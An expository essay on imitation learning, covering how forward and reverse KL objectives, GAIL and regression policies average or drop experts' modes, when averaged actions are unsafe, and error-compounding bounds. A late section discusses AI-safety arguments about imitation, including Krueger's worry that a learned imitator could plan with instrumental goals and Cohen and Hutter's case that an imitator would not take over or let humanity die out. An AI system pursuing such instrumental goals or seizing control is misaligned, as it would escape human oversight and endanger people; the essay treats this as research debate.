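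AIRL and FAIRL did about equally well. On a simulated running robot with four demonstrations, AIRL scored 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924, while behaviour cloning scored −62. On a four-legged robot, AIRL scored 6,024, FAIRL 6,607 and behaviour cloning 82. Behaviour cloning and FAIRL both use forward KL, so Ghasemipour and colleagues attributed FAIRL's higher scores to matching the situations the expert encountered.

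Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that their results neither supported nor ruled out an advantage for reverse KL's mode-seeking, and that a proper test would need experts with several modes. Their analysis also suggests why FAIRL could go wrong with such experts. Its reward for an action approaches zero as the expert's probability of taking that action approaches zero, whereas AIRL's reward falls without limit. FAIRL therefore does little to discourage a policy from choosing actions in the gap between modes.

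### GAIL with several modes

In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained GAIL on demonstrations that used more than one strategy. In one task, the expert moved a point around a plane, tracing three different kinds of circle. GAIL produced circular paths but did not separate the three kinds, and Li and colleagues describe the result as an attempt at an average policy.

Their driving test used 80 human demonstrations of overtaking another car, on the left or on the right. GAIL's car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. This failure differs from steering into the other car. The car completed one manoeuvre and then moved to where the other manoeuvre would have left it. Li and colleagues blame the discriminator, which judged single observation–action pairs. A run can match the expert pair by pair even when no expert drove the whole route. Their driving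 policies were also Gaussians with a fixed width, so the policy class may have contributed. (Their own method adds a code that selects a strategy.)

A more flexible policy does not necessarily cover every mode. *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* (2018) trained a form of GAIL whose policy was a mixture of several components, on a task with several goals and 300 demonstrations. The components' means moved closer together during training, and the policy reached fewer of the goals than the paper's own method did. The usual performance score, average return, was similar for both methods, so it did not reflect the difference in goals reached.

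Researchers disagree about how to classify GAIL. Ke and colleagues group Jensen-Shannon with forward KL in their introduction, while Ghasemipour and colleagues count GAIL as more mode-seeking than behaviour cloning. The bandit is consistent with both views because the ranking flips at e = 0.25. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) states that GAIL cannot handle demonstrations with several modes and calls the result mode collapse, but the behaviour it describes is mode averaging, a blend of strategies that matches no expert.

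GAIL's behaviour may also depend on which reward it uses. Let D be the discriminator's estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe a learner that maximises log D, which falls without limit as D approaches zero. The objective in Li and colleagues' paper amounts to a reward of −log(1 − D), which never drops below zero. An in-between action that the discriminator spots easily therefore earns a far lower reward under log D. Neither paper compares the two rewards on experts with several modes.

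*f-GAIL* (2020) learns the function f, which defines the divergence, from the demonstrations while training the policy, rather than fixing a divergence in advance. It reports better policies than those trained with preset divergences, but a divergence that fits the demonstrations well may not keep the policy from choosing actions that lie between the experts' modes.

### Why reverse KL is hard to estimate

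Forward KL is convenient because its average is over the expert's actions, which are on record. The only other ingredient is the probability that the policy gives to each of those actions, and the network outputs that directly. Reverse KL needs the opposite:

E[ log q(x) − log p(x) ], averaged over the policy's own actions.

The second term is the expert's probability of doing what the policy just did. Demonstrations are samples of the expert's behaviour and don't include this probability. An expert who was never seen driving at −0.3 m may never do so, or may do so once in a thousand runs. In the second case, a hundred demonstrations would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, but whether the expert ever does it determines whether the reverse KL is finite or infinite.

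Observations such as camera images make this harder because the same image rarely occurs twice. Each image comes with a single expert action, so the learner has to infer from similar images whether another action would also have been acceptable.

Ke and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network, φ, which plays the part of a discriminator. For any f-divergence,

D_f(p, q) ≥ E_p[ φ(x) ] − E_q[ f*(φ(x)) ],

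where f* is a function derived from f (its convex conjugate) and E_p and E_q are averages over the expert's and the learner's samples. Training φ to make the right-hand side as large as possible brings it close to the true divergence. The learner then changes its policy to make this estimate smaller, and the two steps alternate.

The best φ for reverse KL is −q(x)/p(x). The in-between actions that the method has to penalise are those the policy takes often and the expert almost never takes. For these actions, q(x)/p(x) is enormous, and there are few or no expert samples from which to learn it. Ke and colleagues warn that an accurate estimate may need an exponentially large number of samples. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a policy can appear close to the expert because φ is inaccurate where the two differ. There is also no useful upper bound, because a finite sample cannot rule out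 that the expert's probability is zero somewhere.

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) also favours reverse KL, arguing that forward KL's averaging can be dangerous. Its method, too, has to learn the ratio between the two distributions from samples.

On the bandit and the grid, where Ke and colleagues could calculate the true values, they underestimated forward KL and Jensen-Shannon by more than reverse KL. They suggest that an average over the learner's samples can miss an infinite forward KL because it never includes actions that only the expert takes. Behaviour cloning avoids this by averaging over the expert's samples. The result shows that reverse KL can be easier to estimate with this technique on tiny problems, but not that the estimate stays accurate in a large space of images and movements.

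An expert who answers questions during training would help. Ke and colleagues prove that the reverse KL between whole runs equals the average reverse KL between actions in the situations the learner reaches, multiplied by the number of steps, T. The learner can therefore compare its actions with the expert's answers in the same situation, which leaves a much simpler ratio to estimate. Their performance guarantee for one such method contains the factor 1 + 1/c, where c is the smallest probability the expert gives to any action. If c is 0.001, errors in the estimated ratio can grow by a factor of 1,001. If the expert never takes the actions between the modes, c is zero and the guarantee doesn't hold.

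Ke and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to add random noise to both the expert's and the learner's behaviour, which removes the empty regions and so keeps the divergence finite. The second is to keep the forward KL loss and add a penalty for violating a constraint that experts follow, such as avoiding obstacles. At the road obstacle, this would penalise collisions directly, whereas reverse KL discourages them only because they are absent from the expert data. However, designers must know the constraint in advance.

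### What a policy loses with a mode

Reverse KL's only penalty for a missing mode is a fixed −log w_j. Suppose the vehicle's policy has learned only the left-hand route, and a parked lorry then blocks that side. The recordings contain many safe passes on the right, but the policy gives them almost no probability, so drawing more samples will not produce one.

If some demonstrations had shown the left side blocked, every expert in them would have gone right, and the policy could have learned that as a separate situation with one mode. The problem arises when the demonstrations don't include the blockage. Without a collision checker, a policy with both modes might also choose the blocked side half the time. With one, the left-hand samples could be rejected and a right-hand sample used instead.

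The surviving mode may also be unsafe, because reverse KL favors modes that are common and easy to fit, regardless of safety. If 60% of the demonstrations came from novices who pass too close to the obstacle, the policy with the lowest reverse KL would usually copy the novices. Forward KL with a two-peaked policy would reproduce both groups, which is not safe either, but would keep the careful route available.

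A policy that can represent several modes can still lose some of them, even when its training doesn't use reverse KL. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) tested the standard Diffusion Policy, a common generative policy, on seven tasks whose demonstrations were evenly divided between strategies. One strategy accounted for 97.6% of the runs on a block-pushing task and 96.7% on a stacking task. On a task with four strategies, the shares were 57.8%, 35.6%, 6.7% and zero. In two tests on a real humanoid robot, where either arm would have worked, the policy used the same arm in every run.

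### Language models

A language model gives a separate probability to every token (a word or part of one), so it never outputs the arithmetic mean of two words. Forward KL can still cause trouble in *distillation*, where a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. *MiniLLM* (2023) argued that a student with limited capacity trained with forward KL puts substantial probability on text that the teacher would almost never write, and used reverse KL instead. Reverse KL is hard to estimate from human demonstrations mainly because the demonstrators' probabilities are unknown, but in distillation the teacher's probabilities are available for anything the student writes.

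In *on-policy distillation*, the student learns from the teacher's scores on text the student wrote. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes reverse KL and mixtures of forward and reverse KL as common choices for the training loss. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that forward KL can make a limited student too diffuse, while reverse KL can make it miss some of the teacher's modes.

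*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports matched comparisons on mathematics in which reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher on average, though in one setting the students' predictions had little variety and their answers became much longer. The survey also notes that reverse KL can increase variety in some conditions, so the labels "covering" and "seeking" do not predict the outcome of every training run.

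Reinforcement learning has the opposite estimation problem. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that forward KL would require samples from the ideal distribution of answers, which are intractable to get. Common methods therefore minimise reverse KL and tend to concentrate on one kind of solution.

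## When the action in between is dangerous and when it is harmless

An action between the experts' modes is dangerous only if it falls outside the set of safe actions, so the danger depends on the shape of that set. In the running example, the obstacle lies in the road between the experts' paths. In other tasks, the action in between may only make a car drive more slowly.

### The convexity condition

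A weighted average of actions a₁, …, a_n has the form

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_n a_n,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The ideal output under squared error has this form, with each weight equal to the share of experts who took that action. Every weighted average of safe actions is safe exactly when the safe set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions.

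If the safe set is not convex, an unsafe action lies on the line between two safe ones, and the experts' average will equal it if they choose those two actions in a certain proportion. If the set is convex, any weighted average of two safe actions is safe by definition. Averaging that result with a third safe action again combines two safe points, so the same step works for any number of actions.

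You can test a shape by drawing it and joining any two points inside it with a straight line. In a disc or a rectangle, the line always stays inside the shape. In a crescent, a line from tip to tip leaves the shape, and if a shape is made of separate regions, a line from one region to another crosses the gap between them. An obstacle splits the range of safe paths into separate regions. At a fork, both roads are safe, but the ground between them is not. A cup has several parts that a gripper can hold, with air between them.

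The condition covers every dataset that safe experts could produce, but a weaker one may be enough for a particular dataset. The average of the experts' actions always lies inside their convex hull, the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around them. If every action in that region is safe, the average is safe however the experts are split, even if the safe set has holes elsewhere. For example, drivers who all pass the obstacle on the left, some at 1.4 m and some at 1.6 m, average to a safe path. Averaging also reduces their random errors. If a hundred drivers each miss their intended path by about 10 cm, independently of one another, their average is off by about 1 cm.

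Convexity also depends on the numbers that describe an action. Rescaling keeps straight lines straight, so it doesn't affect convexity, but other changes of coordinates can bend them. If two drivers head 10° either side of north, north is a good compromise. But if the recording stores their compass headings as 350° and 10°, the average is 180°, which is south.

Robot arms have a similar problem. Suppose two experts put the hand in the same place, one with the elbow up and one with it down. Their demonstrations agree if the recording stores hand positions but disagree if it stores joint angles, as with Bishop's two-link arm. An engineer could keep only one solution for each target, but would have to choose consistently. *Embodied Self-Supervised Learning (EMSSL) with Sampling and Training Coordination* (2023) warns that careless filtering can leave solutions at neighbouring positions that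 bring back the non-convex problem. A network that learns "elbow up" at one target and "elbow down" a centimetre away may still blend the two.

### The obstacle at any split

With a share p of the experts passing on the left, the average path lies at 1.5(1 − 2p) metres and hits the obstacle when

1/6 ≤ p ≤ 5/6.

Small datasets rarely fall outside this range by chance. If experts have no preference and an engineer records ten runs, at least nine go the same way only about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of cases, the averaged action causes a collision.

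Outside the range, the experts' 50 cm of clearance shrinks by 3 cm for each percentage point of experts who choose the other side. With 85% on one side, only 5 cm is left, so an ordinary steering error could cause a collision.

The dangerous range also depends on how far from the obstacle the experts pass. If they pass at distance d from the centre and the collision zone extends to distance w, the average path collides when p lies between ½(1 − w/d) and ½(1 + w/d). The range shrinks to between about 33% and 67% if the experts pass at 3 m, and widens to between about 4.5% and 95.5% if they pass at 1.1 m. If the experts split evenly, the average path goes through the centre whatever the passing distance.

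That last result depends on the two routes being symmetrical. Suppose the road is wider on the right and experts who go right pass at +4 m. An even split then averages to +1.25 m, which clears the obstacle by 25 cm. If 60% go left, the average is +0.7 m and the vehicle crashes. In testing, a policy trained on the even split would pass safely every time, on a path that no expert drove, but a modest change in the training data would make it fail.

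### Overtaking and merging

In *VADv2*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe two situations in which human drivers reasonably differ. A driver behind another vehicle may stay in lane or change lanes to overtake, and a driver facing an oncoming car may yield or overtake. They argue that when the feasible actions form a non-convex set, a planner trained by regression may produce an intermediate action that creates a safety risk. They give this as a reason for their own design, which predicts a probability for each of many candidate paths, not as a report of crashes.

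A half-finished lane change is worse than either staying in the lane or completing the change, because it exposes the car to traffic in both lanes. For example, lanes might be 3.5 m wide and cars 1.8 m wide, with each car in the middle of its lane. A car that then moves halfway across, 1.75 m to the side, still overlaps the car ahead by 5 cm and also overlaps any car in the next lane by 5 cm.

Demonstrations alone do not show which parts of the gap are dangerous, because no expert went there. Jiang and colleagues add this information during training by penalising candidate paths that would cross a road boundary or conflict with the recorded movements of other road users.

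In a merge, the obstacle is another moving car. If half the experts pull in 15 m ahead of it and half pull in 15 m behind it, the average position is level with it. Driving alongside is harmless while the merging car still has its own lane, but puts the two cars on a collision course once the merging car starts to move across.

*Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) shows how delaying a choice can be useful. Its planner prepares separate branches for different ways other drivers might behave, rather than learning by averaging demonstrations. In one simulated highway merge, the car initially commits to neither the gap ahead of another vehicle nor the gap behind it, and chooses as the uncertainty falls. An averaging policy might look much the same for the first few seconds. But the planner delays its choice by design, and nothing in a regression loss would make the averaging policy choose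 a gap before the lane runs out.

The paper reports 100 random merges and counts cars that got stuck on the merging lane separately from cars that collided. An undecided car can end up in either group. A stuck car fails to complete the task, but on a quiet road it may hurt nobody.

### Grasping

An averaged action can fail without being dangerous. If some people pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a policy that averages their grasps may close the gripper on the air between the two. The robot then fails to pick up the cup, but it may do no damage.

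How much a missed grasp matters depends on the cup and on what the robot does next. Tipping over an empty plastic beaker is a nuisance, but spilling a mug of hot coffee could scald someone. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. They also note that a closed gripper does not prove a secure hold. A robot that assumes it has the cup because its gripper closed could move on to the next step without the cup or with a poor grip on it.

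### Half of one procedure and half of another

Many actions have several parts that belong together. With the oncoming car, suppose yielding means braking and staying in lane, while overtaking means accelerating and pulling out. A policy that takes its speed from one expert strategy and its steering from the other can accelerate towards the car in front, or pull out and brake, which leaves it moving slowly in the path of oncoming traffic.

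Mixing parts in this way differs from averaging, and one can be safe where the other is not. Suppose two heaters share a circuit that can supply 3 kW. One expert runs the first heater at 2 kW and leaves the second off, and another expert does the reverse. The average is 1 kW each, which the circuit can supply. The safe settings form a triangle (neither heater below zero, no more than 3 kW in total), which is convex, so any average of safe settings is also safe. But taking each heater's setting from the expert who had it on gives a total of 4 kW and trips the breaker.

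Mixing the experts' individual settings is reliably safe only if every combination of them is safe. Even a convex set of safe actions can exclude some combinations, as in the heater example. A policy can produce mixtures when it chooses each part of an action separately, as it does when it minimises absolute error by taking the median of each coordinate.

Mode switching mixes procedures over time. Someone making tea may put the teabag in the pot or in the cup. A robot that puts the teabag in the pot and then pours the hot water into the cup ends up with a cup of hot water instead of tea, even though it copied a real step each time. With a chemical process or heavy machinery, the same kind of mistake could be dangerous. Gao and colleagues recommend judging policies by how consistently they carry out each strategy and how often each one succeeds, instead of by average trajectory error, which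 can hide this fault.

### Gaps with nothing harmful in them

The average of "turn left" and "turn right" is "drive straight on", which keeps the car on a road at a crossroads but takes it off the road at a T-junction. The demonstrations could contain identical steering in both places, so a policy's success at the crossroads would be no evidence that it would succeed at the T-junction. A robot that stands still because opposite velocity commands cancel out is usually harmless in a corridor, but would be in danger on a railway crossing.

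Sometimes the user wants the action in between. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes a method that learned to drive straight even though every demonstration turned left or right. It inferred which behaviour the safety constraints allow, then chose a new action for a new goal. An imitation baseline given the same demonstrations failed because it could only turn left or right. The inferred constraints were grounds for treating the untried action as safe, whereas a regression policy produces the same action merely by averaging the demonstrations.

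### Averaged speeds

The best-documented case in which averaging helped concerns speed. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) studies policies that drive in the CARLA simulator by predicting *waypoints*, the positions the car should reach at fixed times over the next two seconds. The expert, a program with access to the simulator's internal state, follows a fixed path along the centre of the lane, so its demonstrations almost never show different steering in the same situation. Its target speed, however, is always one of four values: 29 km/h for normal driving, 18 in intersections, 7 near pedestrians and 0 when it has to stop.

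The trained policy used the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h. When it approached a green light that might turn red, it slowed down. It also slowed for a cyclist who might cut in, and the lower speed let it stop in time.

Jaeger and colleagues attribute the intermediate speeds to interpolation between modes. This can happen even though they trained the waypoints with absolute error, which favours the median at a single observation. The expert's position one second ahead also depends on exactly when it starts to brake, so the recorded positions are spread out between the extremes and the median can fall there too. The network's continuity could add to the effect.

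To test whether the blending mattered, they trained another policy to predict the path and the speed separately, with a probability for each of four speeds. In one version the car drove at the most likely speed, and in another at the probability-weighted average of the four. They also tried a policy that predicted two sets of waypoints and selected one.

| What the policy outputs | Collisions with vehicles per km | Collisions with static objects per km | Driving score |
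|---|---|---|---|
| One set of waypoints | 0.70 | 0.10 | 49 |
| Two sets, one selected | 1.13 | 0.20 | 47 |
| Path and most likely speed | 1.25 | 0.03 | 40 |
| Path and weighted average speed | 0.83 | 0.02 | 50 |

The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Both designs that committed to a single mode hit other vehicles more often than the two that blended. The driving scores of the waypoint policies varied by about 8 points between training runs, so small differences in the table are weak evidence. Comparing the most likely speed with the weighted average is the most informative, because only the method of choosing the speed changed.

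A moderately likely danger can still justify slowing down. Suppose the policy assigns a 60% probability to driving at 29 km/h and 40% to stopping. Taking the most likely action means driving at 29 km/h, as if the danger did not exist. The weighted average is 17.4 km/h. At that speed, the car needs only 36% of the braking distance it would need at 29 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

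A policy can also get this benefit without averaging. The policy that predicts speeds also brakes fully once the probability of having to stop exceeds a threshold. In a later version trained on more data, lowering the threshold from 50% to 33% reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.73 to 0.61 per km, while the share of the route completed fell from 98% to 96%. For their final model, Jaeger and colleagues subtracted 2 m/s from the target speeds to prevent rear-end collisions. Much of the advantage of averaging may therefore come from driving more slowly when the policy is uncertain, which a designer can build in explicitly.

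The averaging policy does not copy the expert well. It drove at speeds the expert never aimed for and had 0.70 collisions with vehicles per km, compared with 0.02 for the expert. Jaeger and colleagues also consider a single set of waypoints undesirable because it hides the policy's uncertainty. When the car stops, all the waypoints fall on the same spot and no longer indicate which way to steer.

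The result also depends on the setting. All the cars drove below 35 km/h, and the lanes contained no static obstacles to steer around. In such traffic, if one speed is safe, a lower one usually is too. The safe speeds then form a convex set, from zero up to some limit, so the average of two safe speeds is also safe.

That changes when a car has to pass either before or after something. Suppose a lorry will block a crossing point 30 m ahead from 2.5 to 5 seconds from now. Some experts drive at 15 m/s and cross after 2 seconds, ahead of the lorry. Others drive at 5 m/s and arrive after 6 seconds, when it has gone. Speeds above 12 m/s or below 6 m/s are safe. If the experts split evenly, their average speed is 10 m/s, and a car at that speed reaches the crossing point after 3 seconds and hits the lorry.

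## Whether copying safe experts gives a safe policy

A policy that copies safe experts can still be unsafe. The vehicle that steers into the obstacle learned from drivers who never did so. Some AI safety researchers have considered imitation a cautious way to build capable AI systems. They reason that a system searching for the best way to reach a goal may find methods its designers never imagined, whereas a copy of a person should do only what that person would do. Some guarantees about imitation do hold, but only under conditions that an averaging policy violates.

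### The copycat argument

Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its main safety advantage would be that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it would not devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano finds the idea more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed.

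He is not very worried that the user may have information the AI lacks, because the AI can predict the user's behaviour from its own sensor readings. But the example with four doors showed that even a perfect prediction of this kind can lead to bad choices.

Christiano's main objection is that machines and people have different abilities. Suppose a person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Under many definitions of a good copy, the robot copies the person best by failing every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks the blocks slowly. The total variation distance from the person's behaviour is 0.95 for a robot that always fails and 1 for one that always succeeds slowly.

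Here the desirable action is one that no demonstrator took, while at the obstacle the undemonstrated action causes the crash. Christiano's diagnosis, that the outcome depends on how a system approximates an objective it cannot meet exactly, fits both cases. He concludes that imitation does not guarantee that the agent will do only what its user would do, and that such a guarantee would not be desirable. As a fallback, he suggests maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, though he acknowledges that maximisation has its own problems.

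### The dispute over learned planning

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raises a different worry. A flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn to approximate the process behind them, including the planning, but will probably get some of it wrong. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, and the model might learn to plan without that limit. Krueger argues that such a planner would be likely to have instrumental goals (goals that help with almost any other goal, such as gaining resources) and could be dangerous. He also allows that the errors may be relatively harmless, and that designers could restrict the model to exclude planners. He says he is quite uncertain how much the issue matters.

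Cohen and Hutter (2025) answer this argument and five others in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, and that one that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did.

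Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument as follows: "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "achieve X as a human would", so a model may learn the simpler one. They reply that a model has to fit all of its training data. Even very thorough human effort is easy to distinguish from a plan that first secures control of the world to ensure success, so the data would be evidence against the simpler concept.

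Mode averaging does little to undermine the argument's conclusion about takeover, because blending two steering commands can kill a passenger but doesn't produce a plan to take over. It does show that the argument depends heavily on the premise that the imitator imitates well. A policy that drives at an obstacle its expert drivers avoided is easy to tell apart from them, so it fails that premise, and the argument gives no assurance against such accidents.

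### Two versions of the premise

"Does only what its experts would do" can mean that the policy's support lies inside the experts' support:

supp π(· | s) ⊆ supp π*(· | s) at every state s,

where π is the policy and π* the experts' behaviour. If the experts never take an unsafe action, neither does such a policy. But support ignores frequency. The robot that always knocks over the blocks meets this condition perfectly, because the person knocks them over 5% of the time.

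Mode switching can also go undetected when s is only the current observation, because each action, taken alone, may match some expert's. To rule this out, s must include the history of the run.

The other version requires the two distributions to be close, which limits how often the policy does things experts rarely do. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for behaviour with no overlap.

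### A bound that grows with the length of the run

Suppose that at each step, the distance is at most e on the states the expert visits. Then over a run of T steps,

P(policy's run is unsafe) ≤ P(expert's run is unsafe) + T e.

To see why, we can run the policy and the expert side by side from the same start, with the world responding identically to identical actions. Until their actions first differ, both are in the same state, which is one the expert visits, so at each step we can draw their actions jointly so that they differ with probability at most e. The chance that they first differ at any particular step is therefore at most e, and the chance that they differ at all in T steps is at most T e. If they never differ, the two runs are identical, so the policy's run is unsafe only if the expert's is.

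With e = 0.001 and T = 500, which is 50 seconds at ten actions a second, the bound is 0.5. A policy that differs from the expert once in a thousand steps could therefore be unsafe in up to half its runs, even if the expert is never unsafe. The bound is only slightly pessimistic, since 39% of runs would contain at least one difference if each step had an independent 0.1% chance of one. For the bound to keep the added risk to 1%, e must be at most 0.00002.

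*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a version of this bound for experts who always take the same action in a given state. The distance is then the chance that the policy's action differs from the expert's.

A comparison of the learner with the expert has to account for everything the expert knows. In the four-door example, the learner exactly matches how often the expert opens each door, given only what the learner observes. But given the location of the good door, the expert opens it with probability 1 and the learner with probability 1/3. The distance between their action distributions is then 2/3, which is also the probability that the learner opens a bad door.

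### What averaging does to the bound

At the obstacle, the regression policy always outputs 0. No expert ever does this, so the policy's distance from the experts is 1, the largest possible value. Its squared error is already at its minimum, so further training cannot bring it closer to them.

A single ambiguous step is enough to make the bound useless. If the policy copies the experts perfectly on the other 499 steps, its average distance per step is only 0.002, yet every run crashes at the obstacle. The bound allows this because 500 × 0.002 = 1, which is a crash probability of 100%.

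However, a policy with a total variation distance of 1 can still be safe, because total variation compares only the probabilities of actions and ignores how far apart the actions are. If the experts drive at exactly −1.5 and +1.5 m, a policy that always outputs −1.49 m has a distance of 1, though it passes safely. A policy that always outputs −1.5 m has a distance of 0.5 and never crashes.

This makes the premise very hard to meet with continuous actions, even when experts never disagree. Simchowitz and colleagues consider learning a function with a slope of at most 1 from n exact samples. A learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its prediction is almost never exactly right. Randomness in the actions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the expert and the policy both vary by 10 cm around their intended paths, and those paths are 1 cm apart, the distance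 between their distributions is 0.04. Over 500 steps that adds up to 20, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1.

An alternative is to measure errors in metres and assume that small changes in an action have small effects. If moving an action by 1 m changes the expected harm by at most L, then the added harm is at most L times the sum of the average errors. An action close to an expert's then counts as a small error. The bound is still uninformative at the obstacle, where the averaged action is 1.5 m from every expert's. If the risk of a collision rises steadily from 0 at 1.5 m from the centre to 1 at the edge of the collision zone, L is 2 per metre and the bound on the added risk is 3, but a probability can never exceed 1.

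### After the first wrong action

The bound above counts a run as lost once the policy and the expert differ. Another approach counts every mistaken step. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when distribution shift makes errors compound, the bound on the number of mistaken steps grows with the square of the run's length. A policy with an error rate of e on the expert's states has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can lead to errors on up to T steps, which gives a bound of T²e. With e = 0.001 and T = 500, the bound is 250 steps, or half the run.

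Averaging also takes the policy outside the states the experts demonstrated. Suppose the experts begin to swing out 20 m before the obstacle, so that in every recording the vehicle is well to one side by the time it is 5 m away. A policy that averages the two manoeuvres is still in the middle of the road at that point, where it has no demonstrations to follow. It leaves the demonstrated states at the first ambiguous step of every run, whereas ordinary compounding starts with an occasional small error.

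The policy may still recover. If the vehicle drifts slightly left early enough, its view will resemble the demonstrations that went left, and the policy may steer further left. Whether it does so in time depends on how the network generalises between the two groups of demonstrations, which the training loss does not measure.

DAgger would supply the missing demonstrations, but if the experts still disagreed there, a regression policy would average their labels too.

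### When longer runs need not be riskier

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that compounding is not inevitable. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

expert's expected reward − policy's expected reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, R is the largest total reward a run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The formula does not include the length of the run. If a run earns 1 for staying safe and 0 otherwise, R is 1. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, about 15,300 demonstrations are enough to keep the added risk below 1%, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

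This is consistent with the T e bound. Foster and colleagues show that more demonstrations directly reduce the chance that the policy and the expert differ anywhere in a run. They also show that this chance is the same whether it is measured along the expert's runs or the policy's, so moving from training to deployment adds no extra factor.

The result holds only if the learner minimises the standard logarithmic loss and the total reward stays bounded as runs get longer. The set of candidate policies must also not grow with the length of the run, which usually means using the same network at every step. Most importantly, the set must contain the expert's policy.

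A separate theorem covers experts who choose sides at random. With n demonstrations, the added risk can then shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations. The slow term is proportional to σ, where σ² measures how much the expected reward depends on which of several possible actions the expert happens to take. Both sides of the obstacle are equally safe, so the choice between them adds nothing to σ² and the faster rate returns (up to a factor of log n). Disagreement between equally good strategies therefore adds little risk if the learner's policy class can represent it.

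A single Gaussian cannot represent experts who take separate routes around an obstacle, so the condition that the learner's class contains the expert policy fails in the case that produces averaging. Foster and colleagues also give a guarantee for learners whose class only approximates the expert. This guarantee adds a term for the mismatch, measured by the chi-squared divergence between whole runs. If the experts vary by 10 cm around each route, the best single Gaussian has a chi-squared divergence of about 7.7 at the obstacle alone, which is too large to give a meaningful bound on a probability, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

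Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learner and the expert did not grow significantly with the length of the run. The gap did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert. On the walking task, the researchers also removed the randomness from the expert's actions, so that experiment did not test experts with several modes.

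### When small errors grow exponentially

Simchowitz and colleagues object that this theory needs the learner to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time, which is feasible for words or chess moves but not for steering angles. They prove that with continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially even when the expert is smooth and has only one mode.

In one of their simplified examples, each step multiplies a vehicle's deviation from the expert's path by either +1.2 or −1.2, and then the policy's correction is added. The expert is always exactly on the path, so the recordings can't be used to tell which sign applies. A correction that cancels the deviation under one sign multiplies its size by 2.4 at each step under the other. The safest smooth compromise is not to correct at all, but even then a deviation of 1 mm grows to 1 m in 38 steps.

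Their main theorem covers a more surprising case, in which the system would settle down if left alone. For some such systems, the error during a run of T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem applies when the learner doesn't know how the system responds, cannot experiment with it, and produces a "simple" policy. A simple policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise that doesn't depend on the state. Smooth regression policies and fixed-width Gaussians, which average modes, both fit this definition.

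Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system and trained a regression policy on it. During training, the policy's error in actual runs rose while its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped their effects. Policies that generated actions by diffusion or in chunks did better than plain regression. A more complex policy may therefore help even when the experts have only one mode, so its success on a task does not prove that averaging was the problem.

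Errors compound less when the demonstrations cover more states. If the recorded states are spread out around the expert's path (because of random disturbances, for example) and the expert reliably corrects deviations, the bound on the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to T. This theorem assumes a smooth expert who always acts the same way in the same state, so it does not cover experts who disagree. If the system is unstable when left alone, in some cases no method that relies only on recordings can prevent the error from growing exponentially.

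These results are compatible with the walking-robot experiment. The exponential growth occurs in systems that Simchowitz and colleagues built to be difficult. One benchmark without this growth is not enough to tell how common such systems are.

### A learner that asks when its models disagree

The strongest reply to these problems is to keep an expert on call. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner with a provable guarantee close to the claim that copying a safe expert gives a safe policy. The learner starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act.

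At each step the learner considers only the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all the models ranked at or above it, where α is a small number set by the designer. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose.

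For example, suppose the actions at the obstacle are left, centre and right, and there are two leading models:

| | Left | Centre | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If a third leading model predicted the centre with certainty, every minimum would be zero, so the learner would always ask. It drives at the centre without asking only if every leading model gives that action some probability.

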